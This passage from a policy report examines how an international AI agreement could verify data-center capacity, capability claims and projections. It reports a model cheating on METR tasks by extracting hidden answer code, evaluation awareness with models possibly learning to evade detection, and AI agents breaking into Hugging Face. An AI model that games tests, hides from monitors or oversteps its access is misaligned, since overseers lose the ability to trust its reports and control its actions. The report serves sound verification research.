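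Both sides are right, but about different units of computing capacity. The Abilene estimate needed a permit or an image to establish the power and a disclosure to identify the chips. If an agreement set limits in gigawatts, images would provide much of the evidence. If it set them in H100-equivalents, the choice of chip could change the result by a factor of several, as the comparison between Inner Mongolia and Texas showed. Heim and Pilz's objection therefore matters most for an agreement between two countries that use very different chips.

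FAS lists other limits of satellite images. Some chillers are indoors, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A substation next to a data center may also supply its neighbors, clouds can hide a site, and images don't show how fast fans are spinning. Thermal images might help show whether a building is running. SatVu, which sells them, claims that its images reveal which parts of a data center are active. FAS reports that SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which should be enough to distinguish neighboring buildings. Such an image might have prevented the mistake at Abilene, though SatVu's claim needs an independent test.

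### Signs of future capacity

Inspectors can't verify a projection, but they can look for the leading indicators that should accompany it. These differ in how early they appear and in how much a developer loses by abandoning them:

| Indicator | What it shows | How far ahead | How easily faked or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Where a site will be and roughly how large it could become | 1 to 3.6 years before the site reaches 1 GW | Cheap to abandon; Lordstown had cleared land but no large data center in April 2026 |
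| Permit | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Usually a year or more | Hard to forge, because an authority holds it, but the developer can leave it unused |
| Grid contract | How much power the site can draw, and from when | About a year to a decade | Applications can be speculative; a contract with a large deposit is costly to abandon |
| Foundations and steel | How many buildings are under way | About a year | Too expensive to fake, but developers can pause |
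| Cooling units | The most power the building could use | Up to about five months | Expensive to fake, but owners may install spare units |
| Chip order | How much computing the power will support | About three months after the sale; longer from the order | Buyers can cancel, resell the chips or send them elsewhere |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives the range of 1 to 3.6 years, the low end of which is xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2. The one-year figure for foundations is an estimate based on Ajman, where builders were still laying them in April 2025 and had nearly a year to go even if the roof was finished by November. Larger campuses take longer because their buildings open one after another.

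Early indicators don't guarantee that a data center will open. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, after work had begun. The indicators are better at ruling out a high projection than at confirming it. Suppose a government projects 10 gigawatts for the end of 2027, and satellite images from December 2026 show existing buildings and construction sites for only 6. If even the fastest developers need a year from clearing land to reach a gigawatt, the other 4 gigawatts will almost certainly be late. The other parties could then refuse to accept the 10-gigawatt figure as a baseline without having to prove that anyone lied.

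Developers can skip some of these steps by moving into an existing building. xAI put its first Colossus data center in a former factory, so there were no new foundations to watch for. At a site like that, the substations, turbines and cooling units are the earliest visible evidence, so observers get a few months of warning instead of a few years.

Epoch's forecasts give some idea of the remaining error. In November 2025 it expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. By April 2026 it did not expect the full 1.2 gigawatts until the last quarter of the year. Abilene had about a gigawatt by November 2026, so the original forecast was probably wrong by no more than about four months. That is fairly good for a site where all the buildings were already visible, but errors are likely to be larger where construction has barely begun. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction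 has started and completion seems likely, which in practice limits its forecasts to the next two or three years. Few physical signs exist today to support a projection for 2031, so a negotiator would have to judge it by contracts and past performance.

### Two tests of a declaration

An agreement might require each country to declare its data centers and the chips in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tests for such a declaration. It is accurate if what the country declared is true, and complete if the country left nothing out.

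Accuracy is easier to check than completeness because inspectors have a list to work from. If a country declares 20 sites and falsifies the figures for 4 of them, inspectors who visit 5 at random have a 72 percent chance of reaching at least one of the false ones. Ten visits raise the chance to 96 percent. But inspectors have no list of undeclared sites to sample from. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, which passed their checks of declared material while it ran a secret weapons program that they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

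Most methods help with both tests, though not equally:

| Method | Accuracy | Completeness | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows which chips a declared site should hold | Exposes chips that factories made but no site declared | Companies keep sales records; no agreement requires a shared registry |
| Inspection | Lets inspectors count the chips | Lets them visit suspected sites and look for hidden rooms | Needs permission more than new technology |
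| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Show how owners use the chips | Little help with chips that lack the devices | Largely unbuilt or untested |
| Satellites and intelligence services | Show construction and approximate power | Can find large undeclared sites | In use now, with the errors described above |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Can expose false entries | Can expose hidden sites | Could start within about a year |

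Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features built into the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. To cheat, a state would have to defeat every layer that covered the violation. Baker and colleagues consider the approach promising, but much of the technology still needs to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it. One of their simpler checks is whether a declaration is plausible. If a major AI company said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, inspectors would have reason to look more closely.

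*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but that access can often substitute for them. For example, if nobody has built a device that proves what a chip is computing, an inspector can examine the machines in the data center. The estimate of a year for human sources, such as spies, informants and official interviews, also comes from this study. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that a strict agreement is possible, but its argument doesn't depend on unproven technology.

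The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues gives a less optimistic near-term outlook, with a five-year estimate for verifying data-center computations. The two studies differ mainly in their assumptions about access. MIRI's substitute works only if governments admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold their companies' most valuable secrets, and perhaps military work. The Oxford estimate allows time to develop ways of checking that reveal less. A government that refuses inspectors today might accept a device that reports only whether a rule was broken.

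Checking a limit on capacity would require much less than this. Inspectors would only have to count chips and identify their type, without learning what the chips compute. They could begin with cameras, serial numbers and access to the buildings. Cameras would also help show that nobody removed the chips after the count.

Checking that declarations are complete would still require finding undeclared chips, and public trackers are far from being able to do this. In September 2026, Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, has mapped the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and says it is missing many data centers below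 100 megawatts. But outsiders can't yet tell whether a missing site is hidden or just unmapped.

A registry would narrow the search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to a declared site. They would then need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement began. The companies they watched would have to include Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, as well as the Taiwanese and South Korean firms that supply Nvidia.

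Koopmanschap and Barten also compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading. This is a serious omission if, as ChinaTalk estimates, smugglers have taken about 450,000 H100-equivalents into China. Those chips would be missing from the importer's records, and the exporter's records would show them in the wrong country.

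### Would anyone find a hidden site?

The chance of finding a hidden data center depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, considered what a site of each size would look like from outside. The last column below assumes the same chip speed and 40 percent use as the earlier training example:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
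|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of modest size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9–10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

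FAS is more skeptical and says that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look generic. Both judgments can be true, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with a million large buildings, inspectors would have a thousand false leads to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

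Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They use sales to estimate an upper limit on hidden capacity. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to named owners, and they think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is, so hidden capacity could exceed this limit. A government could order a company to move chips from a known site to a secret one.

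It could also put the site underground and generate the power there. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much. Analysts looking for unusual demand on the electricity grid would then find nothing. They might detect the excavation, but they may not be able to tell a data center from a bunker or a mine. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

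Most of these sites would be easiest to spot during construction, when there are crews, trucks and cleared ground. Satellite companies keep old images, so investigators who suspect a finished building could check how it was built. This would help less with a converted factory or warehouse. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters, each of which would be harder to notice.

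How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement limits. Proposals to cap training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a state could exceed the lowest cap in three days but would need almost eight years to reach the highest. Even with 100,000, it would need more than nine months to reach 10^27. Enforcing a strict cap therefore requires finding sites that inspectors probably can't find today, which is mostly unnecessary for a loose cap.

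One hidden site is a smaller problem for an agreement that limits a country's total capacity. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would add about 6 percent. That is less than the usual error in Epoch's power estimates for known sites. Ten such clusters would add more than 50 percent, but the state would have to conceal ten construction projects.

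## Checking claims about capability

An AI model's capability is harder to check than the number of chips in a hall, which two inspectors should agree on. Two people can honestly test the same model and get very different scores, because a score depends on the test, the tools the model may use, the computing it may spend on each problem and how the tester counts failures.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

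ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all the games. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

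| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, reasoning effort changed the score more than threefold, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With OpenAI's features, effort hardly affected the score. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the lower-scoring run, so a cap on test spending would not have excluded the higher score.

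ARC Prize reports both figures because they have different uses. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, so a negotiator needs its figure to judge who is ahead. The figure from the other harness is closer to what a capable user could get out of the model. A limit on dangerous abilities should use that figure, because a user who wants to do harm will pick the set-up that works best.

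OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9 percent score. Many reports then compared it with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this. On the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, but comparing across harnesses makes the rise look nearly thirteenfold. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol.

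### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on what the tester does with such attempts:

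| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

A model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as either a success or a failure may be wrong. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

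If an agreement had required inspections once a model reached 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well short under METR's usual rule but exceeded the threshold under the other two. METR did conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so the check was not fully independent.

### Tests with wrong answers

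Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems and the subject of several forecasts discussed earlier, was for a long time the standard measure of programming ability. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.

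The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems its model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed problems are still about 16 percent of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would have scored about 84 percent, below the 88 percent that the median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected by the end of 2025.

The audit was also limited because OpenAI left out the problems that o3 passed reliably. Models pass tests that are too lenient, so the audit could find flaws that made models look worse than they are, but hardly any that made them look better. Because OpenAI competes on these tests, someone else should audit the other 362 problems.

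OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, found roughly 30 percent of the tasks flawed and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' published histories. If 30 percent of the public problems were flawed, the best model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones to score 80.3 percent. Either many of the flaws were harmless or the model got its answers without solving the problems.

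### When a low score is the better one

Under an agreement that limits capability, AI companies would want low scores, and they could get them without falsifying anything. If the limit were 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could test Astra on the Standard harness at medium effort and truthfully report 38.6 percent.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible faults partly reassuring, since they showed that OpenAI's monitoring was catching problems. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether it has.

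A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that does something difficult under fair conditions can do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or testers may not have found the set-up in which it succeeds. Data center inspectors have the same problem with undeclared sites, because failing to find one proves little. A low score is useful evidence only when someone who wanted a high one has tried hard to get it. In an agreement between rivals, that person would be the other side's expert.

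### Tests before release

Four kinds of check were available in 2026. The oldest is a test by outsiders shortly before a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of such tests from GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British government institutes and private groups such as METR had tested its models, and that testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, which makes them financially independent of the companies, but their access has depended on the companies' agreement.

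Such a test can establish that a particular version can do something dangerous, but not what happened before that version existed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, long before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in that conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

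### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access." The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons,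 needs approval to publish.

OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk across the company's models and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to and may withhold material for security or trade secrecy |
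| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behavior, over six weeks from early December | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

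OpenAI has not given outside evaluators the access Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four partner organizations can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agreed that they fall short of the pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)).

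Some of the terms are still useful because they will at least show readers where the gaps are. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish anything that employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The best evidence of what close access can achieve is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study began before the September promise, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as separate from the embedded program, whose results are apparently still to come. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, but METR arrived at 1.9 because it could include unreleased models (Infobae).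 An outsider who tested only public models would have missed that part of the trend.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's reasons. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk showing other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

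Even with this access, METR couldn't be certain whether a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (Zvi). Anthropic had written the threshold itself and invited the evaluators in, advantages that a treaty threshold would not have.

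Time also limits what outside researchers can check. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days in total on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

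### Auditors and state laws

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the leading American companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI described the pledge as a promise of independent assessments of its "safety controls", and presents its four pilots as part of keeping it (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). An audit of such controls can establish whether a company monitors its models as it claims to. This could help a foreign government judge how careful the company is, but it would provide very little information about what the models can do.

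State law can impose requirements on AI developers, whereas the accord is voluntary, but it doesn't reach a developer in Hangzhou. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't make them hire any. If a law did require an audit, it would mostly check whether a company followed its own published rules. A lawsuit may reveal more, because it can force a company to hand over documents that it would keep from an outside evaluator. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents.

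### Who pays the evaluator

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Commercial firms of this kind usually depend on their clients' fees.

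Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back, so it has a reason to avoid needless quarrels. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, but if an evaluator found that a model had passed a treaty limit, the delay would mean that only the developer and evaluator knew for some weeks.

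### What a capability clause would need

A clause that limits capability, or starts a duty at some level of it, has to name a test. A neutral party has to hold the test problems, because a developer who has seen them can train a model on them. None of today's testers would look neutral to both Washington and Beijing. The institutes belong to governments, and METR is a Californian nonprofit that works with the British institute and advises the European AI Office. A new body could take half its problems from each side. But if the developer runs the test on its own computers, it can record the problems. If the new body runs the test instead, it needs a copy of the model, which is about the most valuable thing a rival could steal. Problems about cyberattacks or weapons are also sensitive because they reveal what their writers know.

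The clause also has to specify the harness, tools, reasoning effort, budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. For a limit, the safest rule is to count the highest score anyone gets with any permitted set-up. Developers know best how to get high scores from their own models, but this rule would give them a strong reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. Even ARC Prize, which ran the Astra test itself, couldn't see the reasoning that OpenAI's features passed between requests.

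Models soon score near the top of a test, so an agreement needs a rule for replacing tests. Models went from 23 to 80 percent on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, and Astra nearly finished ARC-AGI-3 in one step. Once every strong model scores close to 100 percent, the test no longer shows differences between the parties. The parties could agree to switch to a new test whenever some model passes 90 percent, and to have testers run the same older models on both tests to convert the limit. If the limit was 60 percent on the old test, and a model that scored 60 there scores 25 on the new one, the new limit is 25. But the conversion depends on which models the testers use. Each side will prefer models that give it a higher limit, and a country whose models happen to do well on the new problems will want to switch early.

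Finally, experts from both sides would need access, because only a rival can be trusted to look hard for a high score. They would also need access to unreleased models, which made the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 at Anthropic. Of all the requirements, this is the furthest from current practice. Anthropic keeps its model architecture even from METR, whose staff it invited, and OpenAI won't let Transluce publish results on its internal models. McCandlish's reason for redacting evidence, that it could help others go faster, applies much more strongly to visitors from a competing state.

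The United States and China might accept a weaker check, in which one trusted evaluator reports only whether a model is above or below the capability threshold. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this, since METR published its conclusions while most of the evidence stayed inside the company. Readers can use those conclusions only if they trust METR, because they can't check them. The two countries would need an evaluator whose conclusions both would accept without being able to check them, and it would have to give a firmer answer than "plausible".

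## Rules that make an accurate projection the best one to give

Inspectors can't check in 2026 how many chips a country will have in 2029, but an agreement can pay or charge each party in 2029 according to what it projected and what it delivered. If the payments are set correctly, a party earns the most by declaring the number it actually expects.

Soviet planners introduced bonuses of this kind in 1971. Until then, a factory earned its bonus by meeting a target, so its manager tried to persuade the planners that it could produce very little. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), reduced the new rules to a formula. The planners set a reference figure and a base bonus, and the manager declares her own figure, which can be above or below the reference. If she delivers at least as much as she declared, she receives

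base + b × (declared − reference) + a × (delivered − declared).

If she delivers less, she receives

base + b × (declared − reference) − g × (declared − delivered).

The rate a must be smaller than b, and b smaller than g. Suppose the reference and the base are both 100, a is 1, b is 2, g is 3, and the factory can produce 120:

| Declared | Base | For the declaration | For the delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
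| 100 | 100 | 0 | +20 | 120 |
| 120 | 100 | +40 | 0 | 140 |
| 150 | 100 | +100 | −90 | 110 |

Each unit she declares earns her 2. If she can produce it, she gives up the 1 she would have earned for delivering it unannounced, so she comes out 1 ahead. If she can't, she pays 3 and ends up 1 behind. She should therefore declare exactly as many units as she can produce.

A manager who isn't sure what she will produce should stop where the two risks balance. If p is the probability of falling short of the declaration, the last unit she adds costs her g − b with probability p and earns her b − a with probability 1 − p. These balance when

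p = (b − a) / (g − a).

With the rates above, p is one half, so she declares the median, which is 120 if every result from 90 to 150 is equally likely. If the planners raise g to 5, p falls to a quarter and she declares 105. A manager who dislikes risk tends to declare less than the formula gives.

The planners can therefore choose how cautious a figure they get. Weitzman advised setting b at the value of a unit promised in advance, a at the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and g at the loss from being one unit short. Between rival states, an unexpected unit of computing power may do harm, so the other parties could set a below zero, also penalizing a country for exceeding its declaration. With a at −3, b at 0 and g at 1, a country would declare a figure it expected to stay below three times in four.

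### Gains outside the formula

The formula assumes that the manager cares only about the bonus. An AI company that projects a high figure may also gain a higher share price, which it keeps for some time whether or not it delivers. If this outside gain is worth k for each extra unit declared, the balance becomes

p = (b + k − a) / (g − a).

In the example, a k of 0.5 raises p to 0.75, and the declaration rises from 120 to 135. The scheme fails when k reaches g − b, which is 1 here. A unit that the speaker will never deliver then costs 3 and brings in 3, so nothing discourages exaggeration. If k is above 1, every invented unit is profitable.

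Raising all three rates together makes the outside gain matter less. If they are ten times as high, a k of 0.5 raises p only from 0.5 to 0.525, and the declaration is 121.5, but the bonuses and fines are also ten times as high. Alternatively, the rule-makers could lower b by exactly k, but they would have to know how much the speaker gains, which the speaker usually keeps secret.

Delay also weakens the fine. Suppose the party receives the reward for its declaration at once but settles the rest three years later, and it discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The fine of 3 is then worth about 2.25 today, so an outside gain of 0.25 per unit is enough to defeat the scheme. A chief executive who expects to have left by then may ignore the fine.

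For AI pledges, k can be large. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, and pledging an extra $20 billion raises its share price by 1 percent. The shareholders gain $10 billion, or 50 cents per dollar pledged. The fine for each dollar the company doesn't spend would have to exceed any reward for pledging it by more than 50 cents. No contract backed Nscale's British pledge, so the fine was zero. Under such terms the formula puts no upper limit on a pledge.

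A fine for falling short also gives a party a reason to build. Weitzman shows that if extra effort costs less than the fine, a factory manager will make up any shortfall by working harder. Soviet planners wanted this because other factories depended on the output. Governments trying to slow a race for computing power would not want to fine each other for cancelling data centers.

The formula also cannot test a baseline, because nobody sees what a country would have built without the agreement. It is better suited to promises of something the other side wants and can count, such as chips delivered or money spent on safety research.

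### Soviet factories and British power lines

The Soviet scheme was compulsory for every enterprise. Published standards required g to be at least 30 percent above b, and a to be at least 30 percent below b. Planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years, which Weitzman thought would weaken the ratchet effect without removing it.

Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation, but he had only sporadic reports of how it worked and declined to judge it until there was more evidence. Some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it after unforeseen events. In the past, the authorities had also adjusted bonus schemes to reduce differences between enterprises. Managers who expect this will discount the formula, because if planners are likely to forgive a shortfall, the real g is lower than the published one.

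Ofgem, the British energy regulator, had better data and courts to enforce its decisions. It sets how much the companies that own power lines and gas pipes can charge customers, so a company benefits from persuading Ofgem that its costs will be high. From 2005, Ofgem offered electricity distributors a menu, which it later called the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem estimated a company's costs, and the company submitted its own forecast. The forecast determined its spending allowance, a fixed payment, and the share it would keep of any savings or bear of any overspending. These are three of the options on the 2005 menu, with Ofgem's estimate set at 100:

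| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Fixed payment | Result if it spends 100 | If it spends 120 | If it spends 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 | **+4.5** | −3.5 | −11.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 | +3.6 | **−2.4** | −8.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | +0.6 | −3.4 | **−7.4** |

A company gets the best result by forecasting accurately, whatever it expects to spend. If it is unsure of its costs, it does best to forecast their average, whereas under Weitzman's formula it does best to forecast the median or another percentile.

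But the reward for accuracy is small. A company that expects to spend 100 loses only 0.9 by forecasting 120. If its inflated forecast also led Ofgem to raise its own estimate from 100 to 105, the company would earn about 5.8 on the same menu, compared with 4.5 for an accurate forecast. This outside gain was also a real possibility, because Ofgem later based its estimates partly on the companies' forecasts.

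In the price controls that began in 2013, companies generally spent less than their allowances. Ofgem (2018) linked this, in workshop slides, to companies forecasting higher costs than they expected, which the menu should have discouraged. The underspending doesn't prove that companies inflated their forecasts, since they may also have become more efficient or paid lower prices than anyone expected. The EU's surplus of carbon allowances was ambiguous in the same way.

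Ofgem stopped using the menu in the price controls that started in April 2021. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) sets out the replacement, which rewards or penalizes companies for the quality of their business plans. According to Utility Week, SP Energy Networks thought the menu was flawed but better than the alternative, and Northern Gas Networks called the new assessment "highly subjective". Northern Gas Networks added that a company could lose money by proposing something ambitious that Ofgem rejected, but would lose nothing by proposing a modest plan. The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem kept the approach in its decisions of December 2025.

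The companies were regulated monopolies that wanted high allowances, so their objections should be read with some caution. But judging the quality of a plan requires a judge both sides accept. Ofgem can impose its judgment on a British company, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

### Deposits in the Texas queue

Under a simpler rule, a party pays a deposit with its projection and gets the money back only if it delivers what it projected. Texas has tried this with data centers that want to connect to its power grid.

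The queue had become implausibly long. *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026) reported that the demand under study had nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 gigawatts to over 200. By late July 2026 it was 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The grid's highest demand ever was 91 gigawatts. Developers could request power at several sites for a single project, and a 2025 state law now makes large applicants disclose such requests. The chair of the state's Public Utility Commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

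The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), decided to study the requests together in a first group called Batch Zero. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to be included. For a gigawatt that comes to $50 million, against tens of billions to build and equip the site. ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September, as given in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, had this result:

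| Category | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, already firmly committed | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load, which will compete for capacity | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

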